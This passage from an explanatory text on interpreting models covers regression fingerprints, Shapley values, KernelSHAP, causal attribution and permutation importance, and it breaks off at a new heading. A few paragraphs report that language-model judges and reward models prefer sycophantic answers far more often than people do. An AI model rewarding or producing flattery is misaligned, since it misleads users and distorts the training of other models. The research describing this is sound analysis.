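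An analyst could instead generate variants that preserve the correlation. These would be more realistic, but the regression would again have to separate the effects of correlated cues. If the number of features were limited, the regression could keep one cue and drop the other almost by chance. KernelSHAP uses a similar regression but weights the variants so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

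### Comparing people and networks on videos

In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used regression to compare people with three vision models. They used 1,200 computer-generated videos from the Physion benchmark, in which objects fall, roll or collide. The task was to predict, from the beginning of each video, whether two particular objects would touch. About 100 people had judged each video. For each vision model, the researchers trained eight small classifiers on its internal representation of the videos and took their majority vote.

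The best model was correct 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people, but the two often made mistakes on different videos. The model's majority answer differed from the human majority on 26.4% of videos. When the researchers split the human raters into two random groups, the groups' majorities differed on only 4.8%. The 4.8% measures how stable the human majority is, not how often two people agree, because each group had about 50 raters and taking the majority hides individual disagreement.

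Li and colleagues then measured 37 physical features of each video. Six described the scene, 24 described motion before the video stopped, and seven described what happened afterwards. For people and for each model, they used ridge regression on these features to predict whether the majority answer was correct. They called the resulting list of 37 weights a strategy fingerprint.

The fingerprints were compared using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.60 to 0.75 between models and 0.27 to 0.34 between models and people, and the similarity between models and people was not statistically significant. Whether the target was still moving when the video stopped had one of the largest weights for the models. Human accuracy was more closely associated with the number of distracting objects and the maximum kinetic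 energy.

These regressions predicted whether the answer was correct, not whether it was "yes" or "no", so a fingerprint can't be read as a list of cue weights. An observer who always answers "yes" is correct exactly when the objects touch, so features that predict contact get positive weights. For an observer who always answers "no", the same features get negative weights. The two fingerprints have a cosine similarity of −1, although neither observer uses any cue.

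The regression can also miss a cue that an observer uses. An observer who relies on one cue and is always correct gets weights of zero, because correctness doesn't vary. The seven features that describe later events cannot have been cues, since neither people nor models saw those events.

Li and colleagues state that the fingerprints capture correlations between features and accuracy, not causal mechanisms. The fingerprints are still useful evidence that people and models find different videos difficult. To compare cue use, the researchers would need to regress predictions, rather than accuracy, on the features visible before the video stopped.

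In a second analysis, Li and colleagues used 89 features to predict how far the models' answers differed from people's. Features visible before the video stopped gave a held-out R² of −0.32, while features of the later outcome gave 0.29. They think this fits the idea that people simulate what will happen next and the models don't. But they acknowledge that the outcome features are correlated with the correct answer by construction, and that only experiments that change the videos could separate the explanations. The gap was smaller when they predicted only whether the models and people disagreed on a video. Visible features scored 0.63 and outcome features 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

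In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) regressed the decisions of people and language models on the same nine text features. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark replies that change their mind. Eight language models played the original poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view. The researchers fitted separate logistic regressions for people and models.

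Longer replies were more persuasive to both people and the models. Replies that shared fewer words with the original post were more persuasive to people, with an odds ratio of 1.15, but less persuasive to the models, with an odds ratio of 0.91. An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature raises the odds of persuasion. Extra noise shrinks logistic weights but does not reverse their sign, so it can't explain this difference by itself. An unmeasured property correlated with new wording, such as argument quality, could still explain it.

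### Checking the weights by editing the text

Developers use language models as judges to choose the better of two answers. They also train reward models, which are networks that score answers to guide the training of other models. Cues in text tend to occur together. For example, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) names expressed confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) as the features most likely to be linked with length.

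In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regressions to choices between the two answers in each of 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. The choices came from researchers and from four language-model judges. The cues were differences between the two answers in length, amount of unique content, and the number, diversity and age of their citations.

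When one answer's citations were one standard deviation more diverse, people were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, and the judges were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely. People preferred answers with fewer citations. Among the judges, Skywork was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more citations, but two others showed no significant preference.

Collinearity among the measured cues was mild. All the variance inflation factors were below 2, which means that the other cues together explained less than half the variance in any one cue. Unmeasured cues, such as the accuracy of the answer, could still bias the estimates, and Hou and colleagues describe their results as correlations.

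They also edited the reference lists in a smaller dataset of 169 pairs and asked the judges to choose again. Replacing publication years with wrong ones, or shuffling the words in titles, made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer the edited answer. In the larger dataset, the average age of the citations had no significant effect on any judge. The datasets are different, but the results suggest that a judge can use publication years even if a regression finds no effect of average citation age. The edits did not change the number or diversity of the citations, so they can't confirm the regression weights on those cues.

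In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rank answers according to written principles that discourage sycophancy, then regressed each model's rankings on scores for 89 behaviours. Sycophancy had a positive weight for Gemma, a weight near zero for Qwen and a negative weight for GPT-OSS. As another check on the weights, they used the weighted sum of scores to select training examples, with a larger penalty on sycophancy. After training, all three models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like it.

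This experiment shows that the weights can help control what a model learns, but not that Gemma relied on sycophancy in its original rankings. Each model produced both the behaviour scores and the rankings, so a mistake in judging an answer could affect both and create a correlation between them. A direct test of reliance would be to make an answer more or less sycophantic, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether Gemma's ranking changed.

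Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues made edits of this kind in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), arguing that simple correlations can mix up several features. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that they became longer, more structured, more technical, more sycophantic or vaguer. Four reward models and three language-model judges then compared the versions. Across the models, the structured version won 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1%. The language-model judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

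Rewriting can change more than the intended cue. *RATE* (2024), which introduced the method that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, demonstrates this with texts in which starting with a vowel was correlated with typing errors. The rewriting model changed the first letter but also corrected the errors, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower the reward. The solution is to rewrite each text twice, first to change the cue and then to change it back, and to compare the two rewritten versions, since the typing errors have been removed from both.

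*RATE* found that these estimates differed substantially from simple comparisons of texts with and without a feature, and suggested that reward models' apparent preference for length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results are broadly compatible with this, since their models' preference for longer answers was much weaker than their preference for structure.

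Even double rewriting doesn't isolate a cue completely. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the original sentence lists three benefits of exercise. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it is more specific and more technical as well as longer. A judge that prefers it may be responding to any of these changes.

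## Shapley values and the treatment of missing features

A Shapley value gives each input feature a share of the credit for one prediction. Like the LMG method, the calculation averages over the orders in which features can be added, but it divides up the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output, rather than R². This requires an output for every subset of the features, but a model normally needs all of them to produce an output. The analyst therefore has to decide how to fill in the missing features, and when cues are correlated, this choice determines whether an unused cue gets credit.

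### Dividing the credit for one prediction

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 for games in which players form coalitions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 members, where parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two do. If the parties join a coalition in random order, the second to join always creates the majority. Each party is second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

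For a prediction, the players are the features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. With p features, the credit of feature j is

φ(j) = (1/p!) · sum over all orders of [v(features before j, plus j) − v(features before j)]

With two features there are two orders, so

φ(1) = ½·[v(1) − v(none)] + ½·[v(1,2) − v(2)]

φ(2) = ½·[v(2) − v(none)] + ½·[v(1,2) − v(1)]

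Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the credit satisfies these four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(all) − v(none).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same credit.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two other value functions, the credits are the same weighted sum of the credits for those two.
- Nullity: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets no credit.

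Many networks have several outputs, such as a score for each category. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that the axioms require a separate set of credits for each output. By linearity, a feature's credit for the difference between a "yes" score and a "no" score is its credit for "yes" minus its credit for "no".

The axioms don't determine what the function v should be. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the choice of v as often the most consequential modelling choice in this kind of attribution.

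### Two ways to fill in unknown features

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, made Shapley values a popular way to explain machine learning models. Researchers use two main value functions with it. If f is the model, x is the input to be explained and X is a random input from the data, the functions are

Marginal: v(S) = average of f when the features in S have their values from x and the others come from X

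Conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over inputs whose features in S match those of x

Suppose the model judges when a car will arrive, the car is 50 metres away, and only its distance is known. For the marginal version, the analyst takes every car in the dataset, changes its distance to 50 metres, leaves its loudness and image size alone, and averages the model's outputs. For the conditional version, the analyst averages the model's outputs only for cars that were 50 metres away, which are louder and look larger than more distant cars.

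Rule A copies cue 1, so v(1) and v(1,2) both equal x1 and v(none) is 0. Only v(2) differs between the versions. The marginal version draws cue 1 without regard to cue 2, so v(2) is 0. In the conditional version, if the cues are normally distributed, cue 1 averages 0.8·x2 when cue 2 equals x2. The marginal credits are

φ(1) = ½·(x1 − 0) + ½·(x1 − 0) = x1

φ(2) = ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(x1 − x1) = 0

and the conditional credits are

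φ(1) = ½·(x1 − 0) + ½·(x1 − 0.8·x2) = x1 − 0.4·x2

φ(2) = ½·(0.8·x2 − 0) + ½·(x1 − x1) = 0.4·x2

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional credits for any weighted sum of two standardised cues. For cue 1, the formula is

φ(1) = w1·x1 + ½·ρ·(w2·x1 − w1·x2)

The table applies both versions to rule A and to rule B, which averages the cues. Each entry lists cue 1's credit first.

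| Input | A, marginal | A, conditional | B, marginal | B, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 and 0 | −0.4 and 0.4 | 0 and 0.5 | −0.2 and 0.7 |
| (1, −1) | 1 and 0 | 1.4 and −0.4 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.9 and −0.9 |

For the input (0, 1), rule A gives its average output, but the conditional version credits cue 2 with 0.4. Someone who knew only that cue 2 was high would expect a high output, and would lower that expectation after learning that cue 1 was average.

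For a weighted sum, the marginal credit of a cue is its weight times the difference between its value and the mean. Dividing the credit by that difference gives the reliance on the cue. A cue with an exactly average value gets no credit, however large its weight.

The conditional version is closely related to LMG. If we multiply each cue's conditional credit under rule A by the output and average over natural inputs, we get 0.68 and 0.32, which are the LMG shares.

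### How KernelSHAP estimates the credits

As with LMG, calculating a value for every subset is usually impractical when there are many features. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates the credits from a sample of subsets:

1. Draw subsets of the features and treat the features outside each subset as unknown.
2. Estimate v(S) for each subset by filling in the unknown features from background data and averaging the model's outputs.
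3. Fit a weighted regression that predicts v(S) from which features are in S, with coefficients that must add up to v(all) − v(none).

A subset with s of the p features gets the weight

(p − 1) / (N·s·(p − s))

where N is the number of subsets of that size. If the regression includes every subset, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With ten features, a subset of one feature has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Unlike the weights in LIME, these follow from the Shapley formula.

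The two-cue example has two subsets to fit, {1} and {2}, with equal weights. For the input (1, 1) under rule A, the conditional values are v(1) = 1 and v(2) = 0.8. Coefficients of 1 and 0.8 would fit them perfectly but add up to 1.8 instead of the required 1. Least squares subtracts half the excess from each, which leaves 0.6 and 0.4.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but used marginal ones in their experiments because they were easier to compute, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The most common software also uses marginal averages, so "SHAP values" reported without further detail are probably the marginal version.

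### Should an unused feature get credit?

Chen and colleagues review both sides of this dispute. They report that Janzing and colleagues, and separately Sundararajan and Najmi, objected to the conditional version because it can give credit to features that a model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed an additional axiom, Dummy, which requires zero credit for a feature whose value never changes the model's output. Under rule A, the conditional credit of 0.4·x2 violates Dummy. It doesn't violate Shapley's nullity axiom, because that axiom applies to v rather than to the model, and v(2) differs from v(none).

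Janzing and colleagues also made a causal argument, which Rozenfeld explains. They distinguish a property of the world from the number entered into a model. Moving a car farther away makes it quieter, but typing a larger distance into a model doesn't change the loudness already entered. Changing one input therefore breaks its correlation with the others, and the marginal average equals the average output after such a change. This is a good reason to prefer the marginal version when the question is what the model computes.

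Those who prefer the conditional version, including Frye et al. and Aas et al., do not want to judge a model on off-distribution inputs. If the features include age and whether someone has a driving licence, the marginal version may require a prediction for a ten-year-old with a licence. That prediction may have little to do with the model's predictions for real people.

This makes no difference for rules A and B, because they are weighted sums. But consider the network from the LIME example, which copies cue 1 unless the cues differ by more than 2, as they rarely do in natural inputs. For the input (2, 2), the two versions give these credits:

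| Version | Cue 1 | Cue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Conditional | 1.19 | 0.81 |

The marginal version gives most of the credit to the cue that the network almost never copies. When it fixes cue 1 at 2 and draws cue 2 from the data, half the inputs have a negative cue 2, and the network copies cue 2 for all of them. The conditional version largely avoids such inputs, but it still gives cue 2 a large credit because the cues are correlated. Its credits are almost the same as the 1.2 and 0.8 it would give for rule A. Neither version gives credits of 2 and 0, which would describe how the network normally decides.

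#### Loans and genes

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments to support their view that the choice depends on the purpose. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on records from the lending company LendingClub to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much more when they used the marginal ranking.

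This result follows almost directly from the definition. For a logistic regression, a feature's marginal credit for the log-odds is how much they change when the feature is set to its average, so ranking features by that credit gives the fastest possible fall. The experiment confirms that marginal credits answer the applicant's question about the model, but it isn't independent evidence for them. It also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without changing the others.

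In the second experiment, the researchers used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 of the 1,000 genes and adding noise, so they knew which genes mattered. After fitting a lasso, they ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. They found more of the 40 genes with the conditional ranking than with the marginal one.

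Marginal Shapley values give no credit to the correlated genes that the lasso drops, whereas conditional values give them some. Chen and colleagues also tried an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, and found that this model spread credit among correlated genes even with marginal values. Conditional values therefore did better partly because they corrected for the lasso. They give a biologist a better list of genes to test, but the list will also include genes that are merely correlated with the ones that matter.

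The conditional version may also help find indirect discrimination, because it can give credit to a sensitive feature that the developer removed from the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could find the features that stand in for the removed one. Like LMG shares, the credits depend on which features the analyst lists. When Chen and colleagues explained their mortality model and added body mass index, which the model did not use, the credits of the four features it did use became smaller.

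#### An average of two causal stories

Rozenfeld rejects the idea that both versions have their uses. He shows that, with two features, the conditional credits are the average of the credits under two opposite causal assumptions. For rule A, these are:

- If cue 1 causes cue 2, cue 1 gets x1 and cue 2 gets 0.
- If cue 2 causes cue 1, cue 1 gets x1 − 0.8·x2 and cue 2 gets 0.8·x2.

The averages are x1 − 0.4·x2 and 0.4·x2, the same kind of compromise as an LMG share. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation and that analysts shouldn't use it when features are correlated. He considers off-distribution inputs a practical problem that analysts can often reduce.

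The derivation is correct, but its conclusion applies only when the goal is a causal explanation. Like an LMG share, a conditional credit can also describe the effect of learning the features in random order, which needs no causal assumption. Conditional credits measure the information that the features carry about the output, while marginal credits come closer to measuring reliance on the features.

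### Estimating the conditional distribution

The conditional version requires estimating how the unknown features vary for every combination of known ones. The marginal version is much easier because it copies values from background data.

The simplest approach is to average over inputs in the dataset that match the known features exactly, but few inputs match when many features are known. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 inputs and ten features, each with five equally common values. If the features were independent, about 32 inputs would match on five given features, but the chance of even one input matching on eight would be only about one in four. With continuous features, there may be no exact matches at all.

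Chen and colleagues describe several alternatives. Mase and colleagues also used inputs that are similar but not identical. Aas and colleagues drew the unknown features from a multivariate normal distribution, from a more flexible version called a Gaussian copula, or from the data. Frye and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns a compressed description of the data, to model the conditional distribution.

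Each method can misestimate the distribution in different ways, and these errors carry over into the credits. If an analyst estimated the correlation in the two-cue example as 0.6 instead of 0.8, the conditional credit of cue 2 under rule A would be 0.3·x2 instead of 0.4·x2, even though the model would be the same. An unused feature's credit comes entirely from the estimated distribution, so it can't be checked against the model.

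Chen and colleagues found a faster way to calculate Shapley values for weighted sums of normally distributed features. The slow part of the calculation depends only on the features' means and correlations, so an analyst can do it once and reuse the result for every input. The computing time for that part still grows exponentially with the number of features, unless the analyst samples the orders in which features are added. In their simulations with three features, estimates from sampled orders were immediately exact when the features were independent, but needed more samples as the correlation rose.

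### Adding a causal graph

An analyst who knows why the cues are correlated can draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and does not need to average over opposite causal assumptions. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, use this graph to define v(S) as the average output after an intervention in the world that sets the features in S. The intervention also changes the features that those in S affect, but not the features that cause them.

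*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives a small example in which X causes M and M causes Y. A model predicts M as 0.5·X + 0.5·Y. Both inputs are 1, so the prediction is 1, compared with an average of 0.5. When X is treated as missing, the expected prediction conditional on Y = 1 is 0.889, because a high Y suggests that X is also high. The causal version, which sets Y to 1 by intervention, gives 0.75, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause. Using the causal version raises X's Shapley value from 0.31 to 0.38 and lowers Y's from 0.19 to 0.13.

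Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values use the graph differently. They include only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so a cause gets all the credit for its influence through other features. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that a cause may lose credit for what it and its effect contribute together, because it can never enter after its effect.

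DAG-SHAP gives credit to the arrows in a causal graph instead of to the features. Suppose cue 1 causes cue 2 and the decision follows rule B. When the arrow from cue 1 to cue 2 is set, cue 2 responds to the actual value of cue 1, while the value that cue 1 sends directly to the output still varies as usual. DAG-SHAP adds the arrows in every order compatible with the graph, averages their contributions, and gives each feature the credit for its outgoing arrows. For the input (1, 1), cue 1 gets 0.5 for its direct effect and 0.4 for its effect through cue 2. Cue 2 gets the remaining 0.1, for the part of its value that cue 1 didn't cause.

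The table compares the methods for the input (1, 1).

| Method | Rule A, cue 1 causes cue 2 | Rule A, cue 2 causes cue 1 | Rule B, cue 1 causes cue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Causal, all orders | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 1 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
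| DAG-SHAP | 1 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 |

The last two methods agree because both rules are weighted sums. They differ if cue 1 causes cue 2 and the rule multiplies the cues. For the input (1, 1), the asymmetric method then gives credits of 0 and 0.2, and DAG-SHAP gives about 0.07 and 0.13. Sun and colleagues list four properties that credits should have and find that, of the eight methods they compare, only theirs has all four. But these properties depend on a view of what credit should mean, and someone who wants to know how much a model relies on its inputs has no reason to require them. For example, when cue 2 causes cue 1, DAG-SHAP gives cue 2 most of the credit under rule A, even though rule A never uses cue 2.

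*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) also follows the paths in a causal graph, but it is meant for larger problems. Its tests on artificial data use graphs with 100 to 1,000 features.

#### What the graph requires

These methods depend on a correct causal graph. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) states the usual assumptions that the analyst knows which features cause which and that no hidden factor causes two of them. The second assumption would fail for the pedestrian's cues if the analyst included loudness and image size but left out distance, which affects both. Algorithms can recover the graph from data in special cases, such as when all relationships are linear and the noise isn't normally distributed, but the analyst usually needs expert knowledge. The methods also don't apply directly to pixels, because the pixel at a given position may show a cat in one photograph and the sky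 in another.

Martin and Haufe use a causal graph to explain the correct answer instead of a model's output. In their example, a doctor tests a patient for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Carbohydrates raise blood glucose but have nothing to do with whether this patient has diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values give a large breakfast negative credit because it offers another explanation for high glucose. Martin and Haufe's method gives breakfast no credit, because it treats the other features as if someone had set them rather than observed them. Both answers are useful, since a good model must lower its estimate after a large breakfast even though breakfast by itself carries no information about diabetes.

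### What attributions can't reveal about a model

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. That inference can fail even for a simple rule, such as one that multiplies two standardized cues with a correlation of 0.8. The rule's average output is 0.8. For the input (0.8, 1), the output is also 0.8 and both cues have a marginal Shapley value of zero, even though changing either cue would change the output.

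Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such failures are unavoidable for a large class of methods. Their theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties:

- Complete: the credits add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the credit that it would get if its own function were the whole model.

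Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope for each feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the input being explained.

The theorem concerns someone who wants to know which of two ways a model responds to one feature within a range around the input, such as whether its output rises or falls as the feature increases. It assumes that some of the baseline inputs lie outside that range, and that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in either way within the range and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

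Any test based only on the attributions then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the probability that a test detects the second behaviour in the least favourable model that has it. Specificity is the probability that the test rules out the second behaviour in the least favourable model that has the first. In this worst case, no test can do better than guessing by coin flip, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each.

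The proof uses the fact that attributions depend on how the model behaves far from the input. Suppose a model has one feature, the baseline inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and we want to explain the output for an input of 1. Model P outputs the feature's value. Model Q's output falls by one unit for each unit increase in the feature between 0.5 and 1.5, and we choose its outputs elsewhere so that its average output equals P's.

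| Feature | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of P | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Output of Q | −1.83 | −0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both models output 1 for this input and 0 on average, so every complete method gives the feature a credit of 1. But a small increase in the feature raises P's output and lowers Q's. With several features, linearity allows the same construction for each one.

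The theorem limits what a user can infer from the credits. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but marginal SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's conditions.

#### How often the inference fails

To measure how often attributions mislead people in practice, which a worst-case theorem doesn't show, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 inputs per dataset, they tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by changing each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simple slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method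 did much better than chance on images.

The way they interpreted the credits may explain part of the poor result. In the first test, they took a higher credit as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. But even in a weighted sum, a feature with a positive weight gets a negative marginal credit when its value is below average. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem if the baseline input sets every feature to its minimum, and it generally did better with that baseline than with one at the average. Their test still reflects real use, since they cite researchers who interpret attributions this way.

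#### What escapes the theorem

The theorem doesn't cover the conditional version of SHAP, which Bilodeau and colleagues left for future work. The two-cue example shows why their proof doesn't apply directly. Rule A is the sum of x1 and a function of cue 2 that is always zero, so a linear method would have to give cue 2 no credit. The conditional version gives it 0.4·x2. But the conditional version doesn't solve the problem of predicting the effect of a change. The two versions are identical when there is only one feature, so the conditional version can't distinguish models P and Q either.

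If the model is a weighted sum, its marginal credits determine its weights, except for features whose value equals their average. For any smooth model, the slope is enough to predict how the output responds to very small changes.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. They consider testing whether a network responds to a watermark that covers ten pixels of an X-ray. If the network's output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, over 90% of cases in which changing those pixels by up to 5% changes the output by more than 1%. By comparison, their KernelSHAP settings of 500 subsets and 100 background inputs imply about 50,000 runs to explain one prediction. But the number of runs needed for the direct test grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together.

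## Permuting a feature or training without it

Permutation importance gives each feature one score for a whole dataset, instead of a separate credit for every prediction. The score is the rise in a model's error when the analyst scrambles that feature. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but it works for any model:

1. Run the model on examples that were not part of its training data, and measure its average error.
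2. Shuffle the values of one feature across the examples, leaving the other features and the correct answers in place.
3. Run the same model on the shuffled examples and measure the error again.
4. Repeat with several random shuffles and report the average rise in error.

In the two-cue example, suppose the correct answer is x1, so rule A, which copies cue 1, makes no errors. Shuffling cue 1 makes rule A output the value of cue 1 from another example. The two values are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, so their average squared difference is 1 + 1 = 2. Shuffling cue 2 doesn't change the output, so the error stays at 0.

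When a weighted sum of standardised cues is fitted by least squares, shuffling a cue with weight w raises the mean squared error by 2w², however correlated the cues are. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) likewise finds that a variable's permutation importance depends on the size of its coefficient, even when the variable is highly collinear with others. Permutation importance is therefore a good measure of how much a linear model relies on a cue.

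Shuffling a feature can raise a model's error even when the feature carries no information about the correct answer. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give the example of a model that outputs x1 − x2 when x2 is an exact copy of x1 and the target is unrelated to both. The output is always 0 and the error is 1, but shuffling x1 raises the error to 3. They also fitted a linear model with interactions to 7,000 simulated examples. The fitted model included the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2 for two nearly identical features unrelated to the target. Through that term alone, shuffling either feature would raise the error by about 0.26, compared with an original error of 0.01.

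### Shuffled inputs that almost never occur

Shuffling a feature breaks its correlation with the others, so it creates inputs unlike the training data, such as a distant car with a huge image. This is harmless for a weighted sum such as rule A, but the training data barely constrain a flexible model's output for such inputs.

The network from the LIME example copies cue 1 unless the cues differ by more than 2, in which case it copies cue 2. If the correct answer is x1, shuffling cue 1 raises the error by 1.08 and shuffling cue 2 raises it by 1.14. Cue 2 gets the higher score even though the network almost never copies it, because the network copies the shuffled cue 2 exactly when that value is far from the correct answer.

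Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, tested whether trained models behave like this. They simulated ten features with values between 0 and 1, and a response equal to a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The weights were 1 for features 1 to 5, and 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for features 6 to 10. Only features 1 and 2 were correlated. They trained linear regressions, random forests and neural networks, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

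At high correlations, the flexible models tended to rank features 1 and 2 above features 3 to 5, although all five have equal weights and should tie. The linear regressions don't have this problem, because their scores depend only on the coefficients and on how much each feature varies.

To explain the distortion, Hooker and colleagues trained 100 forests and 100 small networks on two correlated features. The response was feature 1 plus noise, a noisy version of rule A. A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time and predicts the average response of the training examples in the same group as the input. When the features are highly correlated, splitting on feature 2 separates high and low responses almost as well as splitting on feature 1, so the trees use both. For the input (1, −1), trees that split mainly on feature 1 predict a high value, while those that split mainly on feature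 2 predict a low one. The forest averages these predictions, so shuffling feature 2 changes its output.

The networks made similar predictions near the training data but widely different ones away from it. These differences add to the error after a shuffle and make features look more important than they are.

The forest's output changes when feature 2 changes, so feature 2's permutation score is accurate for the shuffled inputs. But the score is misleading as a description of the forest's usual decisions or of what the response depends on. Marginal Shapley values have the same weakness.

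### Shuffling among realistic values

Conditional permutation replaces a feature with a value it could plausibly have, given the other features. In the two-cue example, the analyst replaces cue 1 with 0.8·x2 plus fresh noise of variance 0.36. The old and new values share the part that cue 2 predicts and differ only in the remainder, so rule A's error increases by 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. Permuting cue 2 still doesn't increase the error.

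Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests in 2008. It divides the examples into bins with similar values of the correlated features and shuffles the feature only within each bin. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, point out that with many correlated features, the bins must be wide to contain enough examples, so some shuffled inputs may again be unrealistic. Another option is to predict the feature from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) notes that this requires an extra model for every feature. The analyst can also preserve the feature's correlation with only some of the others, a compromise that *xplainfi* calls relative feature importance.

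The more realistic inputs change what the score means. For a weighted sum of two cues, conditional permutation gives a cue a score of 2w²·(1 − ρ²), where w is the cue's weight and ρ is the correlation between the cues. The score therefore falls towards 0 as the correlation rises. Rule A copies cue 1, but at a correlation of 0.99 cue 1 scores only 0.04. An uncorrelated third cue with a weight of 0.2 would score 0.08.

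Hooker and colleagues nevertheless prefer conditional methods to unrestricted shuffling. Zhu and Apley consider the understated scores just as worrying as the off-distribution inputs. Zhu and Apley are more convincing when the question is how much a model relies on a feature, since a score of 0.04 would suggest that rule A barely uses its only cue. Conditional permutation is more useful for asking what information a feature adds. Ewald and colleagues show that a nonzero score means the feature carries information about the correct answer that the other features lack, even if the model is poor. A zero score doesn't prove the opposite, because the model may have failed to learn from the feature.

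#### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features, in 2015 as a way to select features. An analyst generates the knockoffs without looking at the correct answers, so that swapping a feature with its knockoff leaves all the correlations among features and knockoffs unchanged. The analyst then trains a model on both and keeps only the features that score clearly higher than their knockoffs. An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of features that score below their knockoffs helps to estimate how many of the selected features are irrelevant.

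Knockoffs can also replace shuffled values in permutation importance. Their definition doesn't fix how closely a knockoff resembles its original. A common construction makes all the knockoffs equally different from their originals, and as different as the correlations allow. In the two-cue example, this gives the knockoff of cue 1 a correlation of 0.8 with cue 2 and 0.6 with cue 1. Replacing cue 1 with its knockoff raises the error under rule A by 2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.80, slightly more than conditional permutation does.

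### Training a new model without the feature

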